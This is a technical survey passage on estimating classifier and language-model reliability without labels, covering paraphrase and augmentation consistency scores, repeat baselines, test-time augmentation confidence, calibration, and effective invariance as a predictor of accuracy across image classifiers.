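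Invalid variants usually make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose one paraphrase in 20 changes the correct answer and each question has three paraphrases. About 14% of questions then have at least one invalid variant. A perfect model would change its answer on all of these questions, so it would be stable on only about 86% of questions despite an accuracy of 100%. A weaker model might miss the altered detail and repeat its old answer, which would still count as stable. Invalid variants can therefore narrow the measured gap between a good model and a poor one, or reverse their order.

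The effect may be large in practice. *From Untestable to Testable* describes about 560,000 tests of three language models on 36 relations. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% of the tests of a single relation, but some of those failures were false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a high rate of false alarms, many of them caused by how answers were compared. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the measure of similarity between the two outputs. In a task about relations between people, 24% arose because more than one answer was valid, as when a model called Charles II the "son" of Charles I and then his "successor".

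The experimenter should decide which variants are valid before seeing the model's answers. Discarding odd-looking variants only when they change the model's answer biases the accuracy estimate upward, because it removes disagreements and keeps equally odd variants on which the model happened to agree.

### Too weak and too strong

*LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for running such tests, includes a relation that adds random spaces to the input. Extra spaces almost never change the correct answer, but they may also change too few of the models' answers to be useful. If five models each change their answer on zero or one of 200 questions, their scores are too close to rank the models.

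A strong transformation preserves the correct answer but produces an input unlike those the model will receive in use. Translation can do this. Janeiro and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on English text only. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, it scored 75.0% in English and 44.5% in Spanish. The most plausible ending to each passage was the same in both languages, so disagreement between the two versions would mostly reflect the model's poor Spanish.

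When the researchers translated HellaSwag into Spanish and back, English models of one, three and eight billion parameters lost 1.5, 2.4 and 3.7 points. The strongest model lost the most, so disagreement on these variants would count most heavily against it.

The experimenter can use a labelled reference set to check whether a transformation is too strong. If accuracy on the variants is close to accuracy on the originals, the transformation has probably not made the task much harder. This doesn't show that the variants are useful, since inserting random spaces would pass the same check. The transformation also needs to make some models change their answers more often than others.

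### Scoring a set of answers

Flip rate and modal share ignore some of the information in a set of answers. Suppose a model gives n answers to variants of one question, and n_k of them are option k. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match:

A = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

In the earlier soil example, the model chose the log three times and the stream once. Four answers make six pairs, of which three match, so A is 0.5.

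Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. With p_k = n_k/n as the share of answers that are option k, it is H = −Σ p_k log p_k. As *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes for repeated runs, it goes from zero, when all n answers match, to log n, when all differ. Dividing by log n and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − H/log n.

For the soil question, H is 0.81 in base 2 and log 4 is 2, so S is 0.59.

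Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce. If A_c is that chance agreement,

κ = (A − A_c)/(1 − A_c).

A model that guesses evenly among four options gives matching answers on a quarter of pairs, so κ for the soil question is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33. The table gives every way four answers to a four-option question can split.

| Split of four answers | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy score | Chance-corrected agreement |
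|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

A model that always picks A falls in the bottom row on every question. Its κ is below zero because its answers agree with each other less often than random guesses would.

With four answers per question, the entropy score has only five possible values, and none lies between 0.59 and 1. Any threshold above 0.6 is therefore met only by unanimous answers. Zhang used four answers per question and an entropy-based score with a threshold of 0.8. Zhang found that the share of answers that were consistent and wrong hardly changed at thresholds above 0.6, and took this as evidence that few of them were borderline cases. But if Zhang's score has the form given here, the share can't change in that range. The two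 scores can't match exactly for every question, because the share fell from 5.24% at a threshold of 0.8 to 5.05% at 1.

Thresholds on the entropy score also don't carry over to a different number of answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) calculates the entropy for seven answers that split four to three. Normalised by log 7, that nearly even split scores 0.65, higher than the 0.59 for four answers that split three to one. Ten answers to a yes-or-no question score at least 0.70, even if they split five to five. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of options, when that number is smaller than n, removes most of this problem. Pairwise agreement avoids it because its expected value stays the same when the experimenter adds more variants of the same kind.

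Chance correction matters most when two tests have different numbers of options or when one answer is very common. Fleiss' kappa (κ), a standard chance-corrected measure, estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs in the whole set. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of yes-or-no questions, two unrelated sets of its answers would agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a κ of only 0.17.

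This doesn't make κ the better predictor of accuracy, because accuracy isn't corrected for chance. If "yes" is the correct answer to 95% of questions, a model that always answers "yes" is 95% accurate, but its κ is undefined because the numerator and denominator are both zero. All these scores use only the model's final answers, while effective invariance and averages of the model's class probabilities also use its confidence.

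### Repeating the unchanged input

An experimenter runs the unchanged question several times at the same temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and measures how often the answers agree, to separate the effect of a transformation from that of random sampling. If the repeats agree on 90% of pairs and the variants on 70%, the transformation accounts for the 20-point difference.

Strictly, the variant needs repeating too. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives answer k to the original, and q_k the probability for the variant. Two runs on the original agree with probability Σp_k², two runs on the variant with probability Σq_k², and one run on each with probability Σp_k q_k. These are related by

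½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) − Σp_k q_k = ½Σ(p_k − q_k)².

The right-hand side is zero only if the transformation leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model answers "log" 60% of the time and "stream" 40% of the time on the original, but always "log" on the variant. Repeats of the original agree with each other 52% of the time, and the original and variant agree 60% of the time. If we compared that 60% only with repeats of the original, the transformation would seem to have made the model more consistent. But repeats of the variant always agree, so the average agreement for the two sets of repeats is 76%, which is 16 points higher than the agreement between original and variant.

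In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) measured agreement across repeats, reordering and rewording on the same nine open models. They used three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. They used five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7 for the repeats, ten arrangements of the options for the reordering and ten prompts for the rewording. The table gives pairwise agreement on MMLU-Pro for five of the models and their mean accuracy across the arrangements.

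| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement across seeds (%) | Agreement across option orders (%) | Agreement across prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 73.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.0 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.5 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.2 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 44.4 | 92.5 | 65.9 | 49.1 |

Qwen-2 7B ranked eighth of the nine models in accuracy but first in agreement across seeds, so repeating the question would have made it look like the most reliable model. Reordering the options lowered its agreement by 27 points, and rewording the prompt lowered it by 43, which dropped it to seventh under rewording. Reordering can also mislead, since the two 70B Llama models had about the same agreement under it even though their accuracy differed by almost ten points.

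Llama-3.1 8B appears to have answered more consistently when the answer options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated, probably because only the repeated runs used random sampling. The seed column is therefore not a proper baseline for the other two, and subtracting one column from another doesn't isolate the effect of a transformation.

The prompts in SCORE also differ in more than wording. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and one restricts the reply to a single letter, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but gives the model less room to work it out. That prompt reduced accuracy so sharply on the two multiple-choice benchmarks that SCORE excluded it from further analysis.

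The reordering test has a different limitation for label-free use, because it requires the answer key to put every correct option under A in one run, under B in the next, and so on. It does show the effect of position clearly. On AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, the accuracy of Mistral Nemo 12B ranged from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on which letter held the correct option. Cyclically rotating the options moves the correct one through the same positions without requiring the key.

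*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) has a better baseline, which is the agreement between repeated runs with unchanged instructions. The study had five models judge other models' outputs on 12 datasets at a temperature close to zero, with an original instruction and four rephrasings for each kind of judgement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 across five runs with unchanged instructions. With rephrased instructions, it fell to an average of 0.40 across the models and tasks in the paper's detailed results, although the paper's text gives 0.24.

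The researchers checked the rephrasings with unusual care. Annotators rated how closely the tasks in each pair of instructions matched, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Ten people then graded answers using the rephrased instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. This indicates that people could apply the different wordings in much the same way, which is stronger evidence of equivalence than a similarity score. There is still some doubt about individual pairs. For example, graders judge whether a response is "understandable" under one instruction and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend" under its rephrasing. A difficult but intelligible response could meet the first criterion and fail the second.

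Subasic and colleagues also found that the similarity between a language model's numerical representations of the rephrasings barely predicted whether the verdicts would agree (correlation −0.11). Nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, though, so a stronger correlation would have been hard to detect. Similarity scores seem unable to rank good paraphrases, although they may still identify bad ones.

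Correcting for chance reversed one of the comparisons. Yes-or-no verdicts were identical more often than rating-scale verdicts (0.32 against 0.14) but had a lower kappa (0.21 against 0.28), because with only two possible verdicts, many of the matches were due to chance.

The researchers also repeated the unchanged instructions at a temperature of 0.7, and kappa fell to 0.39, almost exactly the average they found for rephrasing at a temperature near zero. If they had rephrased the instructions at 0.7 without also repeating the original ones, they could have mistaken changes caused by random sampling alone for effects of the wording.

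## Confidence in a single prediction from transformed copies of the input

Most image classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the prediction, and that number, the maximum softmax, is the usual measure of confidence. It separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but many wrong answers also get a value close to 1. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Yuval Bahat and Gregory Shakhnarovich improve on this measure by running the same classifier on transformed copies of the image.

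The method starts from scene-specific accuracy, which is how often a classifier would be right about photographs of one particular thing, rather than images across a whole dataset. The photographs might show the same dog from different angles and in different light. If the classifier would recognise the dog in nearly all of them, its answer for the one photograph we have is probably right.

We don't have the other photographs or the correct label, so Bahat and Shakhnarovich use transformed copies in place of the photographs and the classifier's own prediction for the original in place of the label. Using the prediction as the label is the riskier replacement, because a classifier that labels this dog a wolf in every copy gets a high score for a wrong answer.

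### Averaging the softmax outputs

The method first classifies the original image and notes the predicted class. It then makes the copies, runs the classifier on each, averages all the softmax outputs (including the original's), and reads off the average for the class noted at the start. With n images in all, x₁ to xₙ, and s_c(xᵢ) as the softmax value that image i gets for the originally predicted class c, the confidence is

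r = (1/n) Σ s_c(xᵢ).

The table shows a made-up example with three copies and three classes.

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mirrored | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Darkened | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The prediction stays "dog", but the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.60. If every softmax output were 0 or 1, the average would be the fraction of images classified as "dog". With outputs between 0 and 1, a copy that the model narrowly classifies as "wolf" lowers the confidence less than one it strongly classifies as "wolf".

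Test-time augmentation usually means taking the prediction itself from the averages. Bahat and Shakhnarovich keep the original prediction in their main results, so their accuracy can't change. When they used the averages to make the prediction instead, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and fell from 89.6% to 76.6% on SVHN (photographed house-number digits). Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging can turn many right predictions into wrong ones even while raising accuracy overall.

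### Selective prediction

A confidence score is most useful when someone else can handle the doubtful cases. In selective prediction, the user accepts the answers whose confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold to accept one more answer at a time traces the risk-coverage curve. The next table shows this for ten hypothetical answers, seven of them right.

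| Answers accepted | Confidence of the last one | Is the last one right? | Coverage (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | yes | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | yes | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | no | 50 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.92 | yes | 60 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.90 | yes | 70 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.85 | no | 80 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.80 | yes | 90 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.70 | no | 100 | 30 |

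A user who tolerates a risk of 15% can accept seven answers, one of which is wrong. With a perfect ranking, the three wrong answers would come last and the user could accept seven with no errors. Drawing the curve requires labels, so someone with only unlabelled scans can rank them by confidence but can't tell which threshold gives a risk of 15%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten answers form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

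### Gains over the maximum softmax

Bahat and Shakhnarovich report a rescaled area based on the risk-coverage curve, and its values match the AUROC in their tables. The table below gives these values as percentages for ten combinations of dataset and classifier. STL-10 and ImageNet contain larger photographs, in 10 and 1,000 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Maximum softmax | Average over copies | Average with bootstrap |
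|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-8 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-8 | 74.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| SVHN | VGG-8 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| STL-10 | ELU | 68.4 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| STL-10 | Wide-ResNet | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| STL-10 | Wide-ResNet, no mirroring in training | 87.8 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| STL-10 | Five Wide-ResNets combined | 90.7 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
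| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNext | 79.3 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

The average over copies beats the maximum softmax every time, but usually by only one or two points. The exception is SVHN, where the maximum softmax was unusually poor. At a risk of 1%, averaging raised coverage on SVHN from 17% to 56%, or about 9,000 more digits out of 22,778. On ImageNet with ResNext, it raised coverage by only 1.7 points at the same risk, or 818 more images out of 49,000.

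The last column uses bootstrapping, which means resampling data many times to see how much a result varies. For an image with n softmax outputs, the method draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this between 100 and 1,000 times, so each image has many scores instead of one. It then sorts the scores from all the images into one list, highest first.

If there are 100 scores per image, the method finds the image that appears most often in the first 100 entries of the list and ranks it first. It then deletes that image's entries and repeats the search for each following place. Bootstrapping assumes independent samples, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich acknowledge that copies of one image aren't independent. They defend the method by saying that it works, but it never adds as much as a point and loses 2.7 points on SVHN, so the simple average seems good enough.

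They used labels to choose the transformations. For each dataset, they set aside between 2% and 10% of the validation images, tested transformations on them, and picked a set that ranked right answers above wrong ones well for all of that dataset's classifiers. The choice makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax of the mirror image alone did almost as well as the original's as a confidence score (85.3 against 85.8). On SVHN, it scored 38.6, which is worse than guessing, against 68.1 for the original, because the classifier hasn't seen mirrored digits.

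Of the 16 transformations they chose for SVHN, 14 shift the image to the right, so the copies don't look much like alternative photographs. One of these moves the 32-pixel-wide image 14 pixels right and 14 pixels up. That would push much of a centred digit out of view, which probably explains why using the averages to choose the prediction did so much damage. Yet these copies produced the largest gain in the table. A transformation can apparently make an image harder to recognise and still help identify fragile predictions. This set would be hard to guess without labels, so the SVHN gain is weak evidence of what a user without labels could expect.

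### Where the copies add nothing

If a classifier gives the same output for every copy, the average is the original softmax value. Training can make a classifier's outputs more similar across copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained one Wide-ResNet on STL-10 with mirrored images and one without, then scored confidence using only the original and its mirror image. This improved the AUROC by 1.4 points for the network trained without mirrored images and by 0.25 points for the one trained with them. With the full set of transformations, the improvements were closer, at 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively.

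Transformed copies also can't help detect errors in a classifier that makes none. Even where they do help, a user has to weigh a gain of a point or two of AUROC against running the classifier 13 to 40 times per image, the number of versions Bahat and Shakhnarovich used. They describe the extra computation as modest, which it is for a doctor with a few scans, but it would matter more to someone sorting millions of photographs.

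### A good ranking with the wrong accuracy

None of this gives the accuracy of a set of answers. The ten answers in the earlier table have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would make the mean equal the accuracy, but it would not change the order of the answers, so the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC would stay the same.

What the mean needs is calibration. A score is calibrated on a dataset if, for every value c, a share c of the answers with that score are right. So among answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. With P(c) as the share of answers that have score c,

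mean score = Σ P(c) × c = Σ P(c) × P(right | c) = accuracy.

The middle step relies on the score being calibrated on the same data whose accuracy we want to estimate. A score calibrated on scans from Beijing may not be calibrated on scans from Guangzhou, and then the step fails. The mean score could still match the accuracy if overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others, but we can't count on that. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Giving all ten answers a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help us find the three wrong ones.

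The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall mean but not in the ECE, so the difference between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE. If the ECE is 0.05, for example, mean confidence is within five percentage points of accuracy.

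Averaging over copies tends to lower confidence when the copies disagree. This should help an overconfident classifier but may harm one whose confidence was already about right. The results in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* fit that pattern. On skin lesions, averaging cut ResNet-18's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.196 to 0.039. On blood cells, it raised the ECE of a small convolutional network from 0.011 to 0.136.

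These experiments chose the prediction from the average and left the original image out of it, so the transformations could do more harm than in Bahat and Shakhnarovich's method. The small network's accuracy on blood cells fell by 15 points with 50 copies. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a slight rotation changed many of their pixels. The paper attributes much of the loss to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages stored during training, because those averages came from unaltered images. Changing only brightness, contrast and sharpness did less harm than flipping, rotating and cropping. A hospital with larger images and a network trained on altered ones might get much better results, but it would need labels to check.

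Results on ordinary photographs are also mixed. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that augmentation often improves the calibration of an ensemble (several networks whose outputs are combined). On ImageNet, however, it made one kind of ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. Milder cropping and temperature scaling each fixed the problem. Temperature scaling divides the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax, and choosing that constant normally requires labels.

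*Just rotate it!* (2024) found that augmentation improved calibration in every case it tested, with random rotations working best. But the baseline assigned 100% confidence to every prediction, which is easy to beat. The settings also came from a search on labelled images, including 5,000 for ImageNet.

A plain average also gives low-confidence predictions the same weight as high-confidence ones. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) proposes adjusting the sharpness of each copy's probabilities according to its confidence before averaging them. In the medical experiments, weighting copies by confidence made little difference to accuracy, and the choice of transformation mattered far more.

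### Rephrased questions

Users of many commercial language models can't see the softmax probabilities behind the answers. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had a model rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times and always took its most probable answer to each version. The final answer was the most frequent one, and its confidence was the share of versions that received it.

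They also explain why this might recover the hidden probability. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and m is its internal score for A minus its score for B. Its probability for A is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Rephrasing the question adds random noise to m, and the model picks A whenever m plus the noise is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean 0 and scale 1, this happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is the model's own probability for A.

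With noise of scale s, m becomes m/s. If m is 2, mild rephrasing with a scale of 1 gives a confidence of 0.88, and rephrasing twice as strong gives 0.73. The confidence therefore depends on how heavily someone rewrites the questions, which is unrelated to how often the model is right. Even when the confidence exactly matches the model's own probability, it gives the correct accuracy only if that probability was calibrated.

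Yang and colleagues again mainly compare their method with assigning 100% confidence to every answer, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. They also compare rephrasing with the model's answer probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, making the questions wordier gave Mistral-7B an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.74 for the probabilities, but it also lowered accuracy from 74% to 60%, so the two AUROCs describe different sets of answers. A bad rewrite can create a new error, which is easy to detect if the model's answers to the other rewrites vary.

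Some of the rewrites were clearly bad. One question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right answer is saliva in the mouth. The wordier version asks which part begins the process "through enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options that mention enzymes. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewrites destroyed the meaning, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) warns of the same problem with paraphrase-based confidence in general.

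*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model's answer to the original question, as Bahat and Shakhnarovich do for images, and uses the variants only to score it. The score is the average similarity between that answer and the answers to the variants, with more weight on variants whose wording is closer to the original. In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar and answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Jay-Z is older, so the answer is wrong. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes", which lowered the confidence to about 0.5.

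Across five language models and four question-answering datasets, SPUQ cut the ECE by about half on average compared with other methods, including resampling the unchanged question. Most of the benefit came from the first five variants. However, Gao and colleagues tuned the method on 30 labelled examples per run, and the tuning could also raise the sampling temperature, so some of the gain over resampling may come from the extra randomness. On a summarisation task the ECE was still 0.21, too large for the mean confidence to be a trustworthy estimate of quality.

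### Rephrasing against plain resampling

The fairest test gives both methods the same number of answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected 12 answers to each, either all from one wording or a few from each of several paraphrases. They then measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. They call AUROC a measure of calibration, but it measures only ranking.

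| Model | Dataset | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat | Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2-Base | TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2-Base | Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Paraphrasing helped the two chat models by three to five points but barely helped the base model, which had no chat training. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model's answers depend too much on the exact wording. If so, resampling answers to a single wording would miss much of the model's uncertainty. The comparison doesn't count the work of writing the paraphrases, but including it probably wouldn't change the result for GPT-3.5, where six answers to six paraphrases did at least as well as 12 answers to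 one wording.

The advantage isn't universal. Yang and colleagues also combined rephrasing with random sampling, and for Llama-2-13B all four rewriting styles gave a lower AUROC than random sampling alone on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also fell in every case. Cox and colleagues' paraphrases didn't reduce accuracy, so the quality of the rewriting may explain the different results.

All of these models are old, and it isn't clear that the gains carry over to current ones. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only with resampling. With five answers to each of 130 prompts, AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. The lowest was for GPT-4o, which made so few errors that its true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.77.

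When a model's probabilities are available, sampling extra answers may not be worthwhile. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied models that choose a software command and fill in its details. Even after tuning, the best resampling method beat the probability of a single answer by at most 0.02 in AUROC, and it did worse on prompts where none of the available commands was relevant.

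With some labelled questions, paraphrases can also be used to produce a set of options with a reliable error rate. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) averages a score over paraphrases and uses labelled data to set a cut-off, so that the model returns a set that should contain the right option 90% of the time. Over seven datasets, the sets contained it 90% to 92% of the time and had about two options on average. The standard guarantee for this method assumes that the labelled questions come from the same source as the new ones, so it does not hold under distribution shift.

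## Image classifiers: does invariance track accuracy across models and test sets?

Averaging a per-image score over a test set gives one number per model. If more accurate models reliably score higher, a hospital could use these numbers to choose between classifiers without labelling its scans.

Early work on this idea relied on labels. Entrants in a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had to predict a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on training data and on test data. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, hoped that a measure that predicted this gap would also help explain why deep learning works. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, were first runners-up with a measure of how much a network's output changes when its input is altered.

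Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Gi and Pal Scores*, altered the training data by increasing amounts and compared the network's accuracy with that of an ideal network that no alteration affects. A longer paper on the same scores, *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), plots accuracy on 10% of the training data against the strength of the alteration. The Gi-score measures how far the network falls short of the ideal one over the whole range. The Pal-score compares accuracy under the strongest 60% of alterations with accuracy under the mildest 10%, so it drops if accuracy collapses under strong alterations. Plotting this curve requires labels, so it can't be done for unlabeled data such as a hospital's new scans.

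### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score that needs no labels, which they call effective invariance (EI). Let p be the model's confidence in its prediction for an image, and p_t its confidence in its prediction for a transformed copy. Then

EI = √(p × p_t) if the two predictions are the same class, and 0 otherwise.

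Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with confidence 0.90 and a rotated copy "dog" with confidence 0.64. The EI is √(0.90 × 0.64), or about 0.76. If the classifier had labeled the rotated copy "wolf", the EI would be 0 regardless of its confidence.

For rotation, they turned each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Rotating by these angles only moves pixels, whereas rotating by 10 degrees would also blend them. They averaged EI over all the images for each angle, then over the three angles. If the classifier labels the second copy a wolf and the third a dog with a confidence of 0.40, the three scores for the photograph are 0.76, 0 and 0.60, which average 0.45. Their other transformation was removing the colour, which gives only one copy per image.

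### 150 models on eight test sets

The study used 150 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Of these, 100 were trained only on the ImageNet training images, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The oldest designs dated from about 2014, and the newest were recent vision transformers.

The eight test sets were the ordinary ImageNet validation images and seven shifted sets:

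- three versions of ImageNet-V2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure
- ImageNet-Sketch, made up of sketches
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, video-game images and other renditions
- ImageNet-Blur, a heavily blurred copy of the validation images
- ImageNet-A, photographs that people selected because a network called ResNet-50 got them wrong.

Deng and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against its EI, one test set at a time. They converted each accuracy a to the logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 95% to 97% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 52%. They did the same with 90 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of tiny photographs, using its own test images and two shifted sets.

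| Transformation | Test sets | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ImageNet sets other than the two hardest | above 0.915 | above 0.875 |
| Greyscale | ImageNet validation, one version of V2, ImageNet-R | above 0.840 | above 0.820 |
| Both | ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Blur | above 0.880 | 0.703 to 0.858 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 and two shifted sets | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
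| Greyscale | CIFAR-10 and two shifted sets | above 0.83 | above 0.83 |

The rotation figures in the top row come from a caption, and the paper's text gives a looser lower bound of 0.840 for both correlations. Either way, the relationship is strong and holds across very different network designs.

For greyscale copies, the correlation between invariance and accuracy was 0.940 on ImageNet-R, 0.900 on the ordinary images and 0.868 on ImageNet-V2. Deng and colleagues suggest that ignoring colour especially helps models recognise objects in paintings and games. If so, the best transformation is one that resembles the distribution shift, which someone can sometimes guess by looking at the unlabelled images.

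Models trained on more data tended to have both higher EI and higher accuracy. Larger datasets show objects from more angles and in more colours, which could improve both. Part of the correlation may therefore come from comparing models trained on very different amounts of data. This matters to a buyer choosing among models trained on the same images, but not to one whose candidates also differ widely in training data.

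### Agreement, confidence or both

EI depends on both agreement and confidence, so a less invariant model can score higher. A model's average EI is the share of images on which its predictions agree, multiplied by its average confidence (the geometric mean) on those images. A model whose predictions agree on 90% of images with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.54. One whose predictions agree on only 70% with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.63, although its predictions change three times as often.

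Deng and colleagues mainly compared EI with Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. JS divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. The table shows both scores for some invented predictions, with the probabilities in the order dog, wolf, fox.

| Original | Rotated copy | Same class? | EI | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.12 | yes | 0.76 | 0.050 |
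| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | yes | 0.35 | 0.0001 |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.36, 0.31 | no | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.90, 0.04 | no | 0 | 0.441 |

The model in the third row is far more stable by JS divergence than the one in the first, even though its answer changed. Its probabilities were nearly equal before the transformation, so they changed only slightly. Hard images often produce such flat probabilities, which can make a weak model look very invariant.

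The results fit this explanation. On the ordinary ImageNet images, JS divergence had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy, which is a good result because a distance should fall as accuracy rises. On three shifted sets, its correlations were −0.17, 0.13 and −0.30. EI's correlation with accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four sets.

This doesn't show how much confidence contributes, because JS divergence ignores both confidence and whether the predicted class changed. Comparing EI with plain agreement is a better test, and the paper's appendix does this for rotation. On the shifted sets, EI, which combines agreement and confidence, tracked accuracy better than plain agreement did, and average confidence alone did poorly. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the improvement over plain agreement.

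Confidence alone did fairly well in a later study with a different collection of models. In *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) found a Spearman correlation of 0.829 between average maximum softmax and accuracy on ImageNet-R. They used 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. This correlation can't be compared directly with one for EI on another collection of models, but it makes it harder to attribute most of EI's success to agreement.

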